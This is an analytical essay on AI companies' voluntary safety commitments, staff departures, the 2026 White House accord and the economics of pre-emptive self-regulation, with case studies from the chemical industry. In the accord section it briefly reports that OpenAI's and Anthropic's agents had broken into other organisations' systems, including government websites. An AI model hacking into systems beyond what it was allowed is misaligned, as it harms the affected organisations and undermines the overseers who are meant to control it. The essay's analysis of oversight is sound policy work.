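The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI didn't say what the information was.

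The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

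Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can welcome outside evaluators on agreed terms and still punish staff who share material in other ways. But Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access only about two weeks before the dismissals became public. OpenAI employees who deal with evaluators now have a reason to say less, even if the company's account is accurate.

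The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. In its reply, OpenAI defended the dismissals and offered no new commitment. The three were hard to replace, but OpenAI evidently decided that it could do without them, which suggests that alignment researchers have less leverage than the competition for AI talent might imply.

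### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In an open letter published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, appealed to researchers he had trained or influenced (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try only to make their own work as safe as possible.

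Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it gives researchers who leave somewhere to go, which makes leaving easier.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander argues that concerned employees should stay at their companies. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that they should quit regardless of what they work on or what rival companies do. Alexander would prefer a coordinated global pause but doubts that one will happen. Without a pause, he argues, someone will build superintelligence, and he wants people who care about alignment to be at the companies that do. He thinks urging staff to quit makes things worse if no pause comes and also makes a pause less likely.

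Many people inside the companies face the same dilemma. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that his former colleagues fear less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and fear sharing responsibility for enormous harm if they continue. He left in late August to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on developers are possible.

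The fear that a less careful person would replace a researcher who quits weakens another argument for staying, that insiders can influence decisions. A developer that can easily replace her can also ignore her if she stays. If it can't easily replace her, staying gives her influence, but quitting would also slow the company down. To justify staying, she has to explain why the company would listen to her when it could manage without her.

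Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that much of the hope may lie in what happens without a pause. But he disagrees with Alexander about resignations, because he thinks people who quit and sound the alarm clearly help raise awareness, and that some departures would probably help even without a pause. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objects to Alexander's fallback plan of having safety-minded companies build dangerous AI first to gain time to make it safe. He thinks this is in practice the same plan as racing to dominate the technology.

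Coxon's case partly supports both camps. His resignation attracted attention that an internal memo wouldn't have, but Hubinger's agreement made it harder to dismiss because he still ran alignment research at Anthropic. Other evidence is skewed because resignations make the news, while a researcher who quietly persuades her managers to delay a launch usually leaves no public trace. Outsiders are therefore likely to underestimate what insiders achieve.

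### Who is left after people quit?

If the people who care most about safety leave, those who remain may object less, and each departure could make the next dispute easier for management to win. The departures from OpenAI in 2024 fit this worry. Leike and Ilya Sutskever left in May; John Schulman, who led alignment work, left in August; and Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. Another safety researcher, Rosie Campbell, then resigned, citing a change in culture since important colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

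But OpenAI still had staff who objected two years later, including Robinson and the three researchers it dismissed. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving employees, so most of the staff who could object in 2026 had joined since early 2023. When a company grows this fast, hiring shapes its workforce more than resignations do.

Competition for jobs at frontier AI developers may discourage criticism from people who don't work there yet. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that AI safety researchers have strong incentives to get along with these developers, and that junior researchers hold back from criticising them. He has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at a lab, and of others who worry about antagonising Anthropic. His evidence is mostly impressions from within his own community.

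## The case that developers act to forestall or shape regulation

A developer that can replace unhappy staff and reassure its investors may still adopt a safety practice because it expects a law. Legislators in Brussels and Washington were already debating AI rules when the first safety frameworks came out. Expecting a law can lead a company to act early for four different reasons:

- It may want to make the law less likely. If developers already test their models, a legislator has a weaker case for forcing them to.
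- It may want to shape the law. Legislators often copy what companies already do, so the company that writes the first framework may end up complying with its own rules.
- It may want to be ready. Building a testing team over two years is cheaper than building one in two months.
- It may want to burden its rivals. A developer that already pays for testing gains if a law makes its competitors pay too.

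When a company adopts a practice to make a law less likely, weaker or more favourable, economists call this pre-emptive self-regulation. Merely preparing for an expected law doesn't count, because the company isn't trying to change it. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied voluntary cuts in pollution, add that a company may also adopt practices voluntarily in the hope of fewer inspections.

The motives can lead a company to take opposite positions on legislation. A company that wants no law will tell legislators that the industry is already handling the problem, while one that wants to burden its rivals will ask them to pass a strict law soon.

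### When heading off a law pays

Suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million, and a voluntary testing programme that makes the law less likely would cost $30 million. Whether the programme is worth buying depends on how likely the law was to begin with:

| | Chance of the law without the programme | Chance with it | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat | 50% | 10% | $50 million | $30 million + $10 million = $40 million |
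| Weak threat | 20% | 4% | $20 million | $30 million + $4 million = $34 million |

The programme cuts the chance of a law by four-fifths in both cases, but the developer adopts it only when the threat is serious. The programme pays for itself only if it lowers the chance by more than 30 percentage points, so a developer facing a 20% chance would turn it down even if it were certain to stop the law. That developer might still buy a $10 million programme that cut the chance by four-fifths, since the expected saving would be $16 million. A weak threat of regulation can therefore produce only cheap voluntary measures.

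A developer has the most reason to prepare for a law when the law is certain, which is also when it has no reason to try to prevent it. Suppose the same $30 million programme does nothing to stop the law but cuts the later cost of complying from $100 million to $60 million. If the law is certain, the developer spends $90 million with the programme and $100 million without it, so it starts early. If the law has only a 50% chance of passing, the developer can expect to spend $60 million with the programme and $50 million without it, so it waits.

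### Why the public might settle for less than a law

The standard model of pre-emptive self-regulation comes from three economists, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. It has a polluting industry on one side and consumers who dislike the pollution on the other, and events happen in this order:

1. The firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They can't reverse this decision later.
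2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, both sides spend money on influence, and their spending determines how strict the law is.
3. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

The firms have an opening because lobbying is expensive. Suppose consumers could win a law that brings them cleaner air worth $100 million, but would have to spend $40 million to get it. They would end up $60 million better off. If the firms offer a clean-up worth slightly more than $60 million to consumers, consumers have no reason to fight. The firms avoid the stricter law and save their own lobbying costs. (In the full model the offer also changes what consumers could win by fighting, but it raises the value of staying at home faster.)

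How much the firms offer voluntarily depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If organising is so hard that consumers would never lobby, the firms offer nothing. As it gets easier, the firms have to offer more. If it becomes very easy, offering enough to keep consumers from lobbying may cost the firms more than the law would, and they may stop volunteering and fight the law instead.

A law would bind the whole industry, so each firm would like the others to pay for preventing it. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms can prevent a law in fewer situations when they can't coordinate, and conclude that antitrust law should let companies agree on voluntary clean-ups. AI developers faced an antitrust challenge in September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI said they would slow down. Four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's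 SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

In the model, under some conditions on how lobbying works, a voluntary deal leaves both consumers and companies better off than a lobbying contest would, because neither side has to pay for lobbying. But the contest would produce a weaker law than is best for society, and a voluntary deal may fall even further short of that.

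Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that firms can't take back what they offer, but Anthropic removed its commitment to pause and Google withdrew its pledge on weapons. It also assumes that consumers can see how much cleaner the air is, but the public can't see whether a developer tested an AI system rigorously, so it may settle for much less than it thinks it is getting.

### Toxic chemicals and the fear of a law

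Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on American factories. Starting in 1987, a federal law required factories to report their releases of more than 400 toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures in June 1989. Releases of 17 of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the three economists say no regulation covered them at the time.

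If fear of a law caused the fall, releases should have been lower in states where a law was more likely. The economists measured that threat by the share of each state's residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, since members of such groups are already organised to lobby. People who care about clean air may move to cleaner states, so the economists used the membership predicted by other facts about a state, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower toxic releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the economists allowed for income, population and land area.

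This fits the model, but other pressures could produce the same pattern. A state with many conservationists probably also has customers who avoid polluters and lawyers ready to sue them. The data can't separate the fear of a law from these pressures.

Publishing the figures may have mattered as much as the threat. Maxwell and colleagues cite research that found companies in the inventory lost $4.1 million in stock value on the day the data came out, and that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than their peers. In the model, information makes it easier for the public to organise, so companies have to do more voluntarily. The disclosures that California's SB 53 requires could work in a similar way.

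### The argument over the 33/50 programme

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of those 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies, which accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases, joined this 33/50 programme. Companies faced no penalty for staying out, dropping out or missing the goal. Those that joined got good publicity, a certificate and some technical help. The industry met the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

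That made the programme look like a triumph for voluntary action, but releases were already falling before it began, so economists asked whether joining made any difference:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and found that it did. They allowed for the fact that companies which join may differ from those which don't, and still found that joining led to a significant fall in releases from 1991 to 1993. Joining lowered companies' current returns but raised investors' expectations of long-run profit. The chance to avoid liability and the cost of future regulation gave companies strong reasons to join.
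- Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found that it didn't. (This is Neha Khanna, a different economist from Madhu Khanna, who worked on the 1999 study.) They looked at 2,034 factories belonging to 197 companies that had joined, and compared factories that made their own commitment with those that didn't. Releases fell, but for reasons that seemed unrelated to the programme.
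- Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used data on individual factories and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. Their estimate shrank when they used company-level data instead.

The choice of comparison may explain much of the disagreement. If a company that joined cleaned up all its factories, comparing its factories with one another would show no effect, even though the programme had worked. Comparing joiners with outsiders avoids this problem, but the companies that join may be the ones that were going to clean up anyway.

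Fear of regulation may also have had an effect that comparing joiners with outsiders could not detect. A new law would have applied to every polluter, so if fear of one drove the clean-up, both groups would have cut their releases and the difference between them would be small. Maxwell and colleagues point out that releases of the 17 chemicals fell 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell only 22%. By singling out those chemicals, the EPA may have signalled to the whole industry what it would regulate next.

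Sam, Innes and Khanna found that joining also helped spur companies to adopt a system for managing their environmental performance, which then reduced releases. An AI developer that sets up an evaluation team to satisfy a voluntary promise could see a similar effect, because the team will keep finding problems whatever the original motive was. But the EPA could check results against figures that companies had to report by law, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous a developer's models are.

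### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, although Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the White House lunch that day.

The companies and the president had good reasons to act that month. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's had reached government websites. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were also five weeks away.

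The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Commitment | First deadlines |
|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and to stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
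| A dedicated team to oversee the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor to assess whether models work as their designers intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee to review the findings | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies choose and pay their own auditors, the audits themselves have no deadline, and the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. When reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." A company that breaks a public promise can still face a claim that it misled people, like the one California's attorney general brought against OpenAI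 in November, but only if a prosecutor or plaintiff decides to bring one.

### The bill that failed the same day

Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but lets a single senator stop the bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set and enforce technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

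Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill went no further that day. He said it gave too much power to the board and the department. He also said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". According to Lau and colleagues, this was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators kept off the fast track that month.

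The accord didn't defeat Warner's bill. Cruz had objected to the bill before the White House released the accord's text, and its chances were poor anyway. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer without reaching the floor.

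A weak threat of this kind should produce only promises that cost little to keep. The accord fits that prediction, because a company with billions in revenue can easily afford a team, an auditor and a committee. Warner's bill would have burdened developers much more, because waiting 45 days before each release gives rivals time to catch up.

The accord may have more influence on the next bill. Asked about legislation that day, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles but didn't commit to writing any. Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, said Congress should bring the industry together and find out what "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, perhaps with some kind of certification. Johnson's response suggests that a voluntary scheme can replace a law, and Tillis's that it can become the first draft of one. The signatories left room for both by writing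 that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

Experiments suggest that voluntary schemes weaken demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House accord came close to that, because it included most of the leading American developers. The experiments concerned the environment, though, and people may react differently to a technology that they fear could escape control.

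The accord also looks like preparation for compulsory audits. Illinois's first are due in 2028, and on 9 September California's governor signed two laws that set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, also proposed audits. A developer that hires its first auditor in December 2026 gets more than a year of practice before the Illinois audits are due.

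Reactions to the accord depended on what people thought of regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Senator Brian Schatz, who sponsored the bill with Warner, asked whether companies heading for record share sales would put safety ahead of their share price.

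### Who signed the European code

The EU's Code of Practice is a useful comparison because the law behind it was already in force when companies had to decide whether to sign, so they could not avoid the law by refusing. The code's main attraction was convenience, since the European Commission had promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than it offered companies that proved compliance in their own way.

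| Company | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed all of it | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed, through SpaceX |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed all of it | Did not sign |

Meta's choices fit this explanation most clearly. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the EU's code of practice created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later Mark Zuckerberg promised "robust internal controls" outside the White House. A company that mainly wanted to avoid binding rules would behave this way, rejecting a code that regulators could enforce and signing an accord that nobody enforces. Meta could reply that the code also covered copyright and paperwork, which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But xAI had the same complaint and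 still signed the safety chapter, as Meta could have done.

Developers can also sign the code without being enthusiastic about the law. French developer Mistral signed it in the same month that its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. Mistral was preparing for a law it wanted to delay, which makes sense because it couldn't be sure its lobbying would work.

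### What developers asked legislators for

Developers have publicly asked for regulation since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Microsoft's president praised two senators' framework for AI legislation as "a strong and positive step" and noted that it built on the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House in July (Smith, 2023). Microsoft had signed those commitments, so it was endorsing a framework that started from its own promises.

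OpenAI had taken a different position in Europe. In a 2022 paper, which Time later published, it told EU officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not a high-risk system in itself. That doesn't strictly contradict Altman's testimony, since the models he wanted to license were far more capable. But OpenAI was asking for strict duties in the United States, where Congress was nowhere near passing any, after arguing against them in the EU, where legislators were about to impose them.

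California forced companies to take positions on actual bills. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes caused by their failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments that would weaken the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm occurred. After legislators had made many of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

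Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a milder bill than SB 1047, in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so its existing commitments would have counted as compliance.

Developers' voluntary practices also shaped California's SB 53. The advocacy group ARI points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds developers to commitments they write themselves. ARI considers it a first step that falls short as a national rule. Such a law is easy for a developer that dislikes regulation to accept, because the developer decides how much to promise. The law also helps developers with demanding frameworks, since it stops rivals from claiming standards that they don't keep.

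Political donations also suggest where companies and their leaders stand on regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, The Straits Times reported. Brockman is also a main backer of Leading the Future, which launched that year with more than $100 million and campaigns against state-by-state AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal, and he may have had other aims, such as faster approval of data centres, so they aren't direct evidence of OpenAI's policy.

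### Strategy or sincere support?

Critics see the developers' calls for rules as a way to control those rules. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had gone further in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups.

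Sincere developers also have a good reason to ask for rules. A company that fears its own technology may still be unwilling to slow down alone, because a less careful rival would take its place. Altman and Amodei both said in September 2026 that they wanted a coordinated slowdown. Altman added that he would have no problem telling investors that OpenAI had put safety first at a financial cost, and Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would need an antitrust exemption (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*).

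General support for regulation doesn't show which reading is right, because a developer that fears a catastrophe and one that wants to raise its rivals' costs both want rules that bind everyone. The details of what each company supports are more informative.

Sacks's accusation fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's main duties apply only to large developers, and Anthropic had proposed exempting smaller companies. If Anthropic was trying to burden anyone, it was large rivals with weaker safety policies, such as Meta and xAI. That motive remains possible, because the law burdens those companies more than it burdens Anthropic.

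A company's support for a rule is also weaker evidence of sincerity when the rule requires little beyond what the company already does. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required little that it wasn't already doing. Its support for SB 1047, which would have exposed it to lawsuits from the state, came late and with conditions. Backing a bill like Warner's by name, including the 45-day wait and the enforcement powers, would be stronger evidence of a developer's sincerity if the bill had a real chance of passing at the time.

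Finally, a company that acts only to prevent a law should do less once the threat of that law has passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. Several developers still published their first safety frameworks over the following weeks. The commitments they made in Seoul and the coming European requirements explain this better than fear of American regulation does.

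The idea that developers adopt safety practices to forestall regulation fits some companies better than others. Meta's record is close to what it predicts. OpenAI has mostly preferred federal rules to state ones, and its existing commitments to new duties. It argued for this most forcefully when a state was close to acting. Anthropic has spent money and political goodwill supporting rules that would bind it, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. But the rules it has backed without reservation were close to the ones it had already written for itself.

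## Did voluntary promises change what companies do?

Developers made safety promises to the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and to the White House again in 2026, and none of the promises carried a penalty. Sceptics think companies used them to advertise what they were already doing. Defenders think a public promise changes conduct anyway, because staff, journalists and rivals can point to it when a company falls short. Settling the matter would require comparing what each company did with what it promised, and with what it would have done if it had promised nothing. Researchers have started on the first comparison but have very little evidence for the second.

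### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough study covers the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text's wording. One indicator, for example, is whether a company lets only staff who need its model weights have access to them. The researchers counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

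The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest at 13%. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic means little, but Apple's score is too far below both for differences in judgement to explain.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (That average gives the data company Palantir zero. Elsewhere in the same paper Palantir gets full marks, which raises the average to 23%.)

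Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Most members earned a point for membership itself, because one indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. That is one point in 30, so it explains only about three percentage points of the gap. Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

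### What the scores leave out

A company gets a point for publishing evidence that it kept a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence and score badly. It could also score well while doing little. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research at the end of 2024, the same year it disbanded its superalignment team.

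The scores also can't show what the promises caused, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Suppose a company met 24 of the 30 indicators at the end of 2024, for a score of 80%. The promise produced 14 improvements if the company had met only ten indicators before signing and would have stopped there, but none if it had already met 20 and would have added the other four anyway.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the early signatories' lead suggests that the second case is common. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the first group's two-month head start can't explain much. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect which companies found it easy to sign.

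### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

If companies mostly do what suits them commercially, they should score well on promises that help sales and badly on promises that protect only strangers. The number of companies with public evidence for each promise partly bears this out:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | High, since this is also advertising |
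| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 | Some, since it shifts blame to users who ignore it |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 | Low for most customers |
| Test for every type of risk the text lists | 2 | Low |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Low |
| Protect model weights in at least one of three ways | 5 | High, but publishing the details may help thieves |

Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. Weight security doesn't fit this pattern, because it scored low even though it also protects the developer's own business. But companies may well be protecting their weights without disclosing how, and some signatories build few models of their own and so have little to protect. The low score is therefore poor evidence that companies neglect security, though some disclosure is possible, since at least one company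 met each of the three indicators.

The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, is inflated because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every listed risk, and only they shared information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Few customers pay for such testing or sharing, so profit alone doesn't explain why the companies did both. But their staff's convictions, or a wish to look responsible to legislators, could explain it just as well as the promise does.

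### What came of the Seoul promise

The clearest change to follow a voluntary promise is the spread of safety frameworks. Three companies had a framework when 16 signed the Seoul promise in May 2024, and 12 had one by the end of 2025. The promise called for a specific document by a set deadline, so anyone could see who had broken it. The approaching European law probably helped too.

Some signatories still didn't do what they had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes policies from Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which weren't among the original 16 signatories, so at least six of those 16 seem to have been missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework from China's Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, and urged France's Mistral to publish a full one.

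The twelve frameworks commit companies to less than their length suggests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

The weaknesses are in the parts that would force a company to act. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many rely on words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most say they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and don't make clear who could order a pause. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several judge their risk by comparison with competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

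Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, and that they judge what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do. They worked at SaferAI, and their benchmark is a risk-management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had already helped write. But a vague company framework is a problem by any standard, because nobody can tell whether the company has broken it.

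Public ratings may push companies to write better frameworks. SaferAI raised Meta's score from 14% to 22% in a year, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta published its first framework during that year, so the Seoul deadline is at least as likely as the rating to have caused the improvement.

### Grades in 2026

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta's grade was up a step from the previous winter's index, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek were down.

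Small changes in these grades may mean little. The institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and major incidents. xAI had failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, which may explain some of the drop in its grade. The grades also depend on the institute's own opinions. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which a careful developer could reasonably decline to endorse. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it doesn't grade weight security because companies disclose too little about it.

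The index reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and that xAI has no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to the decision whether to release the model. A framework with these gaps depends on the goodwill of the executives it is supposed to restrain. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that four leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also weakened earlier pledges to pause.

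Five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. xAI was one of them, but its practices did not impress reviewers, and its overall grade fell to an F.

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish reports since January 2026, but those reports may not make their conduct much easier to check. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer complies if its system cards already contain the required information, so its first report under the law can look the same as its last voluntary one. Developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but they send those assessments to a state agency and needn't publish them.

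The law may do more for weight security, on which most signatories of the White House commitments had published nothing. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a framework must now explain how the developer secures its unreleased weights. METR had already found security measures for weights in 11 companies' policies, so the law mostly makes permanent what companies had begun to promise voluntarily.

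### Responsible Care

All of these assessments rely mainly on what companies publish. To see whether promises reduce harm, it helps to look at the chemical industry, where somebody measured the harm. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Thousands of people had died after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980.

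Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't set an amount. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no threat of punishment behind it.

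King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members polluted less. They used the toxic releases that factories had to report under federal law, covering 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and counted a factory as dirty for its type if it released more.

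Companies that polluted heavily for their type, large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain than the first, since the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. They found no sign in any version of the analysis that the programme had helped its members improve faster. Releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could point to real progress that the programme hadn't caused.

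King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A code that anyone can sign makes careless companies look careful, so they have the most to gain from joining. Once they join, they face less pressure from the public and regulators and can relax their efforts.

The code seems to have shielded poor performers who were already in the association, but there is little sign that it attracted new ones. The programme's original participants were the association's existing members, who had to adopt the code to stay in. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty companies to join afterwards.

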